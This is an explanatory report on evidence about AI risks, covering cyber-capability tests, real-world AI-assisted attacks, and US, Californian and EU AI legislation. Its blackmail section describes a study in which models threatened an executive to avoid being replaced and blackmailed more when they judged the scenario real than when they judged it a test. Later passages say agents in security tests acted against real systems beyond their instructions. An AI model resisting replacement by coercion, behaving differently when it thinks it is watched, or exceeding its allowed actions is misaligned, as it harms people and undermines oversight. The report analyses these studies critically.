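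The institute also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so elicitation was not part of the test. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users. These safeguards may help for only a limited time if models that anyone can download catch up. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that two such models matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months before. If the gap stays that size, which it may not, people could have Zero Energy's level of ability without OpenAI's safeguards some time in 2027.

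### Did Mythos Preview add anything?

Zero Energy had no comparison group of human attackers with ordinary tools, so it can't measure uplift. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review published in June, comes closer to measuring it by comparing Mythos Preview with what earlier models could do. The review separates finding a weakness in software from working out how to exploit one.

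For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says this is because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on several benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show a large difference. Harder tests that came later did show a large difference.

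The evidence on finding weaknesses is more ambiguous, even though it comes from real software. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their code. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 3.6 times the 2025 level by May. But the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same spending. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

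Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report. A higher count of flaws found could reflect a better model or a bigger budget, and comparing two models with the same budget on the same code could show which.

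### From the test network to real attacks

The October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, were an unplanned test of the later links. Security researchers found two critical flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026).

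By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This shows that at least some attackers could use the flaws. The quick fixes and access restrictions may have stopped them elsewhere, but attackers might also have held back or gone unnoticed, and five days is too short to tell. The defence also kept people from using some of the sites normally.

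The wider record is also mixed. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

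The statements may be compatible, because attacks can increase more slowly than the number of flaws that defenders find. Incidents also take weeks to become known. A few months with little reported harm after an alarming test result are therefore weak evidence that the alarm was false.

The attacks the NCSC described looked little like Zero Energy. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attackers used widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run. They were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this could change.

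A test of whether the best model can defeat a well-defended network would not have predicted this harm, because the attackers needed only a cheap model and a company that had neglected its security. Running cheap models against a range of ordinary networks and counting how many they can enter per $1,000 might give a more useful forecast for the next few months. Zero Energy is more informative about what attackers may later be able to do to careful companies, if the ability spreads and those companies don't improve their defences.

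### The blackmail scenarios

A model can also cause harm when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. For this to happen, it has to encounter a situation that prompts the harmful behavior, have the access to act on it, and get past any controls in place.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested for such behavior by giving 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

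In their blackmail test, Lynch and colleagues deliberately closed off other ways for the models to achieve their goals. They also conceded that putting so many important facts close together might have made the models more likely to choose blackmail, and said they knew of no such case in real use.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise the methods used to study "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then wanted to believe in the apes' abilities and made much of striking anecdotes. Herbert Terrace and his team, who had tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, later studied their film of him and found that many of his signs copied his teachers'. Summerfield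 and colleagues argue that studies of scheming, similarly, often rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions and a clear hypothesis, and describe models as if they had human motives.

Some parts of this criticism apply to the blackmail study more than others. The study reports rates over many runs and for many models, so it is more than an anecdote. It also has a control condition, in which the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its goals, and the blackmail disappeared. But a model trained on a great deal of fiction may recognise a plot in which blackmail comes next. The control doesn't rule out this explanation, because it also removes much of the plot. A stronger control would keep the threat of replacement but hide the affair among hundreds of dull emails, or give the model a proper way to object.

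Defenders of such tests reply that an artificial scenario can still show that a behavior is possible. They are right, which matters when a developer claims that training has removed the behavior. The model's motive doesn't change this, because a threatening email does the same harm to the executive who receives it even if the model was only continuing a story.

The 96% figure can't be converted into a risk for a company that gives an agent access to its email. The rate of blackmail in real use is how often a model faces a situation like the one tested, multiplied by how often it then resorts to blackmail. Nobody knows the first rate, and the study estimates the second only for a situation that its designers built to provoke blackmail.

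The scenario could also understate what a model would do in a real situation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the result doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it fits the other evidence on evaluation awareness.

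Events in 2026 strengthened the argument from possibility. Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity test, without an invented affair or threat of replacement to provoke it. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. But testers had told these models to attack something. The incidents are evidence that agents exceed their instructions, but they provide little evidence about whether an office assistant would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

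### Which way is each result likely to be wrong?

Each of these studies has features that could make the danger look greater than it is and others that could hide it.

| Evidence | Links it tests | Why it may overstate danger | Why it may understate danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's written biology tasks | Ability, elicitation, uplift | No laboratory work | Novices often got less out of the models than the models could do alone |
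| Active Site trial | Elicitation, uplift, some obstacles | Laboratory and materials provided; filters off | Models from mid-2025; novices only; few completions |
| Zero Energy | Ability, some obstacles | Nobody responding to alerts; extra starting access; safeguards off | Limited budget; no human expert; no internet |
| Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview | Ability, some evidence on uplift | More spending may explain the extra flaws found | Several benchmarks were near their maximum score |
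| Blackmail scenarios | Whether a model will act harmfully in one situation | Other options closed off; clues close together | Models may behave better when they suspect a test |

The conditions of a test also determine which results are informative. When testers remove most of the obstacles, a failure is reassuring, because the model couldn't do the task even with help. A success doesn't show whether the later steps toward harm would also succeed. When the users are inexperienced or the models are old, a clear benefit would be alarming, since better users and newer models would probably do more, but finding no benefit is only weakly reassuring.

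GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is somewhat reassuring about that model, because it failed despite the head start and the absence of defenders, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. The success of the two newer models shows that a hardened network without active defenders is no longer enough to stop the best AI, but it doesn't show how well an alert security team would do. The Active Site null result came from novices using old models, so it should reassure people least about the most important case, a trained biologist with a current model.

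## Is AI policy moving faster than the evidence?

The newest models in Active Site's laboratory trial were about six months old when it came out in February 2026. By the start of that month, US state lawmakers had introduced at least 240 AI bills that year, according to an estimate in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Because these are bills rather than laws, their number alone doesn't show that policy is hasty. People who argue about the speed of AI policy often mix up three comparisons: political talk against evidence, binding law against evidence, and law against what AI can do.

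AI policy has moved faster than the evidence in some cases but not in others. Policy discussion has grown much faster than law. Some binding laws came before anyone had agreed how to measure what they required, while others followed visible harm. AI's abilities have advanced faster than both law and published research, most clearly in software.

### Many bills, few duties for companies

The table shows the number of AI bills and laws in the US states. The first two columns come from *2025 State of State AI Policy* and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), both by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. The third comes from a separate count at New York University, reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

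| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted, whole year | Laws enacted by 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | – | – |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | – |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 121 |
| 2026 | 1,561 by March | – | 109 |

The number of state AI bills nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of laws enacted rose by less than half. In 2026 lawmakers introduced more bills by March than in all of 2025, yet by July they had enacted 10% fewer laws than a year earlier. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and 29 states had enacted a new AI law by 1 July 2026, down from 39 a year earlier. But the department had filed no lawsuits by September, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026).

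The totals depend on what each tracker counts as an AI bill. In March 2026, MultiState had counted 1,561, while the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted just over 800. Growth in one tracker's count is therefore better evidence than any single total.

Most of the laws also require little of AI companies. Of the 144 that MultiState counted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates, and 22 applied only to public bodies. That leaves 28 with specific duties for private companies that develop or use AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) used a narrower definition and found a similar number, 20 out of 210 bills.

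*State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that lawmakers have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology. That may be true of particular bills, but the number of bills isn't evidence of that. If 20 states copy the same chatbot rule, the total rises by 20 but the evidence needed stays the same. Some bills also only set up a study group, which can be a way to gather evidence.

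AI was newly prominent in the elections of November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. Nine winning candidates for governor backed a moratorium on data centres, according to MultiState. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

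*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 8 October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. The poll measures worry, and people can have good reasons to worry that are unrelated to benchmarks. For example, a household can notice a higher electricity bill without a study of AI agents, though it would need a study of electricity costs to know how much of the increase came from data centres.

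### California's second attempt

California is the clearest case of a government asking for evidence before it legislated. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a small model could be as dangerous as a large one and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

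Newsom then commissioned a report from experts, who published it on 17 June 2025. They warned of "irreversible harms", such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, and proposed rules on transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. It mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto and about 15 weeks after the report (dates from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, 2026).

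The expert report came before SB 53, but it reviewed existing research and did not measure the risk directly. The trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, for example, was still recruiting. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the proposed law changed more than the evidence did. Requiring companies to disclose what they know can be justified by a plausible danger and some reason to think they know more than the public. Making them liable for severe harm, or requiring them to be able to shut a model down, needs a stronger case that such harm is likely and that the measures would prevent it. SB 53 also imposed less on an industry that had fought SB 1047, so politics may explain its success just as well as the report does.

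California moved faster on its next step. The state adopted two laws on independent checks of advanced models in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and several AI agents went beyond their instructions. Newsom ordered officials to finish the framework for one of the laws by May 2027. Illinois had already passed a law requiring outside audits from January 2028. Lawmakers seem to have responded more to incidents than to studies, though the incidents were not evidence that audits would have prevented them.

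### The EU AI Act

The European Union wrote a much broader law and then had to postpone part of it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the AI Act, with no rules for general-purpose models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act entered into force, with rules for such models added |
| February 2025 | The first bans began to apply |
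| April 2025 | Standards bodies missed the deadline for the technical standards |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models began |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of those duties would have begun |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The duties will now begin, in two stages |

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten million billion billion) to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk.

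The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations marked the limit of people's experience with AI models, and no experiment had shown that danger begins there. In its published questions and answers on the Act, the Commission explained that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. It added that the threshold would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose abilities nobody yet understood well enough.

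The threshold is therefore a weak measure of danger. It can catch a large model that is harmless and miss a small one that is good at hacking. The attackers that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in November 2026 used cheap open models or resold access, not necessarily the largest systems. The threshold also counts the computing used to train a model but not the computing used to answer a question, even though McFadyen and colleagues found that using more computing to answer keeps raising scores. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training.

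The compute threshold has practical advantages, though. A developer knows roughly how much computing a model will use before training starts, but can't test for dangerous abilities until the model exists, and those tests may still miss something. Under the Act, developers can also contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models or change the threshold. By 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the threshold, far more than the one or two the rule first described. Training compute alone doesn't show whether the additional models deserved the scrutiny.

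The Act's other main set of rules covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which tell a company how to test its system and give it legal protection if it follows them. The standards bodies were supposed to finish by April 2025, but late that year they were aiming for the end of 2026, after most of the duties were due to begin.

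The July 2026 amendment delayed those duties by 16 months, or by a year for AI built into products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline.

In this case, binding law came before the evidence. The EU required companies to reach an appropriate level of robustness before Europe's experts had agreed how to measure it. Measuring it is hard, since Rabanser and colleagues needed twelve metrics for the reliability of agents alone. But the delay doesn't prove that the duties were unwise, because companies had also lobbied for relief, and the Commission presented the amendment as a way to simplify rules and help European firms compete.

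In May 2024, Colorado became one of the first US states to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing and medical care. Lawmakers postponed the law before it took effect, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that drops the duties on "algorithmic discrimination" and keeps those on transparency. The new law takes effect in January 2027. Stanford HAI treats the original as a case study in how hard it is to put sweeping rules into practice.

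### Nudification apps

The EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as well, and began to apply on 2 December 2026.

In this case, the harm came before the ban. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children and posted them online. The Commission's draft of the amendment, from November 2025, had not included a ban on tools that make such images. Minnesota passed the first US ban on these tools in the spring of 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. A federal law of May 2025 already required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report.

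Lawmakers could move quickly because this rule needs little evidence about AI systems. A nudification app does harm when it works as intended, so nobody has to forecast how often it will do harm. A single demonstration shows what the app is for. But to regulate a general chatbot, lawmakers have to know how often it does harm and how much a safeguard would hinder its other users.

Bengio and colleagues write that misuse of AI for intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Without such data, the EU will find it hard to tell in two years whether its ban reduced the number of images or moved their makers to tools outside its reach.

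### How old is the evidence when it arrives?

Researchers can't study the effect of a model until it exists, and a trial with people takes months to plan, run and analyse. The table gives the dates for three trials.

| Trial | Models released | Data collected | Published | Age of the models at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial with programmers | Mostly by February 2025 | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | About 5 months or more |
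| Active Site's laboratory trial | By August 2025 | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Penda Health's randomised trial | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | April to July 2025 | 2026 | At least 19 months |

Slow publication explains only part of the delay. GPT-4o was 11 months old when the Penda trial enrolled its first patient, because Penda had built, tested and adjusted its tool around that model. A clinic could switch to a newer model halfway through a trial, but then the result would not apply to either model alone.

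These trials are fairly typical. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median age of the models at publication was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. It rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. More than two-thirds of the 2026 publications tested models that were at least a year old.

Medical research has a similar lag. By the second quarter of 2026, the newest model family named in a medical study was on average about 18 months old, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). If researchers had kept using their 2023 mix of models, the average would have been nearly 33 months. They are switching to newer models, but more slowly than companies release them.

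Testing an old model would matter less if papers made the model's age clear. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. In a sample of their abstracts, about half drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. A lawmaker who reads that "AI" gives poor medical advice may not realise that the finding concerns a model most people no longer use.

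Gringras also measured how far the tested models trailed the best one available. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, the median gap was 10.45 points overall but 3.52 points among the 746 papers with reported test dates. Estimated test dates may account for some of the larger gap, or researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models.

Old evidence tends to understate how much good or harm current systems can do. It can also make a fault look current after developers have fixed it.

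Some evidence can be produced faster, but it usually addresses a narrower question. The UK AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It could do so because the test involved no human participants and no waiting for patients to recover. Such a test shows what a model can do, but lawmakers usually also need to know what happens when people use it.

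### Five doublings behind

METR estimates that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a study of 18-month-old models is five doublings behind current systems. If the study found a time horizon of one hour, the time horizon of current systems would be about 32 hours.

The projected growth depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January estimate for the period since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days, which would increase the horizon about 18-fold in 18 months. Its estimate for the whole period since 2019 is a doubling every 196 days, which would increase it about sevenfold. Even at the slower rate, the study would be a poor guide to what AI can now do in software.

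The calculation may not apply outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common habit of reading METR's results as a forecast for office work in general. Lewis (2026) raises a deeper problem in *General capability*. The degrees on a thermometer are all the same size, but no measure of AI capability has equal units. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 16 hours to 32, so a model with 32 times the horizon isn't necessarily 32 times as capable or useful.

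Some findings also go out of date more slowly than others. The Oxford trial's figures for how often GPT-4o named the right condition are out of date, but its finding that people leave out symptoms they don't know are important depends less on the model. A newer model might reduce the problem by asking better questions, but researchers would have to test that. Likewise, the share of companies in McKinsey's survey that reported higher earnings from AI hardly changed in a year when models improved greatly. For questions about patients, staff or profits, a study from 18 months ago may still be a reasonable guide.

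### What evidence reaches US regulators?

Even current research has no effect on a rule if nobody shows it to the regulator. US federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite public comments, which they must consider before issuing the final rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They extracted the citations from each comment and compared them across commenters, adjusting for comment length.

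In documents of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more laws and government documents than the businesses themselves but about as little research.

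Tran and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the AI industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they suspect may be a way to delay rules. But a count of citations is a rough measure of evidence. A company that describes failures in its own product without citing anything would score zero, yet it may tell a regulator more than a university that cites 30 papers. Businesses cited websites more than any other type of source, and the study doesn't show whether those websites held technical reports or advertising.

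The study also found no sign that businesses cite themselves unusually often. Just 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. A regulator who wants independent evidence would do better to check who wrote each source than who sent the comment.

About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more of the recent ones probably will. Preprints get evidence to regulators sooner. *When Technology Outruns Science* found that in 2023 the models in preprints had a median age of 142 days at publication, compared with 261 days for those in journal articles. But regulators who rely on preprints may act on mistakes that reviewers or later checks would have caught. An early preprint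 of the Princeton study of agent reliability, for instance, miscalculated one of its main measures, and the published version corrected it.

An executive order of May 2025 directs US agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Some of the most relevant work on advanced AI could not meet that standard even after peer review. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's deployment simulation because the conversations are private, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's judgement of its research.

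Tran and colleagues could not measure how much the comments matter, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Businesses can also reach lawmakers by testifying at congressional hearings. According to Stanford HAI, the industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the current Congress, while universities' share fell from 26% to 15%.

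### Can law keep up with capability?

Almost everywhere, law changes more slowly than AI capabilities. The first duties for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act hadn't mentioned, took effect more than four years after that proposal. Illinois passed its audit law in May 2026, but the audits start 19 months later. If time horizons in software keep growing at the rate METR currently measures, they will double about five times in between. That extrapolation may be wrong, but the auditors should expect to examine systems quite unlike those the legislators had in mind.

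How much this matters depends on how the law is written. A rule tied to a technical detail, such as the number of operations used to train a model, needs revision as the technology changes, but a duty to disclose a model's known dangers can stay the same even as those dangers change. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, written for a trade association of technology firms, objects to broad definitions and liability because they leave companies unsure what the law requires. This uncertainty is a real problem, and it hurts small companies most. But a law that describes today's systems more precisely will need to be rewritten sooner.

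Older laws sometimes apply to AI without being rewritten. Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for what it told people. As MultiState recounts, a Canadian tribunal rejected this defence and held the airline liable. The tribunal didn't need a benchmark score or a new AI law to reach its decision, and a shop whose AI refund agent makes a false promise could expect a similar defence to fail.

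## Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

The Canadian tribunal could rule on Air Canada's chatbot after a passenger had lost money, because the loss was small and the airline could repay it. Lawmakers who fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon can't safely wait for the first case, and they can't be sure there will ever be one. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

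David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025), which quotes the passage, adds that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology, makes the dilemma worse. Lawmakers who wait for evidence still need time to pass a law after they get it.

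The early history of the internet shows how waiting can make problems harder to fix. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from experts, describes how researchers documented 339 computer-related crimes in 1976 and suggested ways to make systems more secure. Policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents. In 1988, a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the internet, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained as the internet grew into a commercial network, and by then they were very hard to remove.

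The US government acted too soon on encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, also mentions that early attempts to regulate cyberspace sometimes overreached.

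### The case for a high standard of evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) was published five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first bill on advanced AI. It warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good, and argued that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It didn't define either phrase, so it is unclear whether, for example, a duty to report accidents would count as highly committal.

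They also proposed that researchers and policymakers agree in advance on how to respond to particular findings. For example, they might agree that if a trial showed AI doubling novices' success at laboratory work, developers would have to restrict access to the models concerned. People who disagree about the likely result could still agree on the response. The plan requires someone to run the trial and finish it in time.

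In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counts the veto among calls to wait until harm has been observed. That is only partly fair, because Newsom asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, which is a kind of forecast, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

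Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid from the physics and frequency of small ones. Neither method works for human extinction by AI, which has no precedent and no reliable theory to predict it.

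That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Their median was 3%, compared with 0.38% for expert forecasters. A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, reliably detecting that flaw would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

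They also object on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think a guess that reasonable people can reject is not enough. In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say a rule needs a stronger justification when it targets harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. A ban on releasing a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) does at least the first two. They also doubt that such restrictions would work for long. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control more and more research.

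### Risk compared with what?

People who want a high standard of evidence often ask for a measure of AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing technology such as internet search engines. Active Site's laboratory trial came close to measuring this because it included a group with only the internet. That group did about as well on the central tasks as the group with AI. Without this comparison, the few successes with AI might have looked alarming.

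A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies describe the risk they will accept from a new model by how much it adds to the risk from existing models or other technologies. Suppose that each of ten successive models raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the one before. Each increase is small, but by the tenth model a successful attack is about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. A regulator could catch this cumulative increase by comparing every model with the same baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022.

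People also disagree about what lawmakers should do while the marginal risk is unknown. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants them to keep existing regulation until they understand that risk. Casper and colleagues respond that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so that condition might never be met. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences that help whatever the marginal risk is. For example, better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI.

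### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the available evidence is biased, and that too high a standard of evidence can block rules that would improve the evidence.

One bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies may also avoid writing down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later be used against the company in court. Companies do sometimes explain their failures. OpenAI published a detailed account of how it missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but users had already noticed that fault.

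Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. They can quickly test whether a model insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. Models that pass this test often still describe people from different groups in subtly different ways, which is harder to detect. A lawmaker who acts only on strong evidence will tend to neglect this subtler bias, even if it affects more people.

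Past experience can be especially misleading about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The record was weak reassurance because nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule that makes developers document their risks. The distinction is useful but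 not always sharp. A required safety assessment is a process rule, but if it takes six months, it also delays the product.

They also accuse Bommasani and colleagues of hiding conflicts of interest in their 2024 article. They say five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. The article listed only academic affiliations. In October 2024 its authors added a note that several of them had other affiliations and that the article expressed their personal views, but they didn't name the companies. A longer article by the same 17 people and three others, published in July 2025, names several of the companies.

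Readers should have had that information from the start, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues identify no such ties for the other 12 authors. The two groups' views have also moved closer together. The 2025 article cites Casper and colleagues, warns that people have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and urges governments to speed up the production of evidence.

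### Is AI like tobacco or oil?

The most serious accusation is that calls for more research are a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues quote three statements that the evidence doesn't yet justify action, and ask readers to match each one to its source. The statements come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047.

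The tobacco and oil cases are well documented. Bommasani and colleagues, in the California report, describe a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, came in 1966. In 1968, researchers told the American Petroleum Institute that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change.

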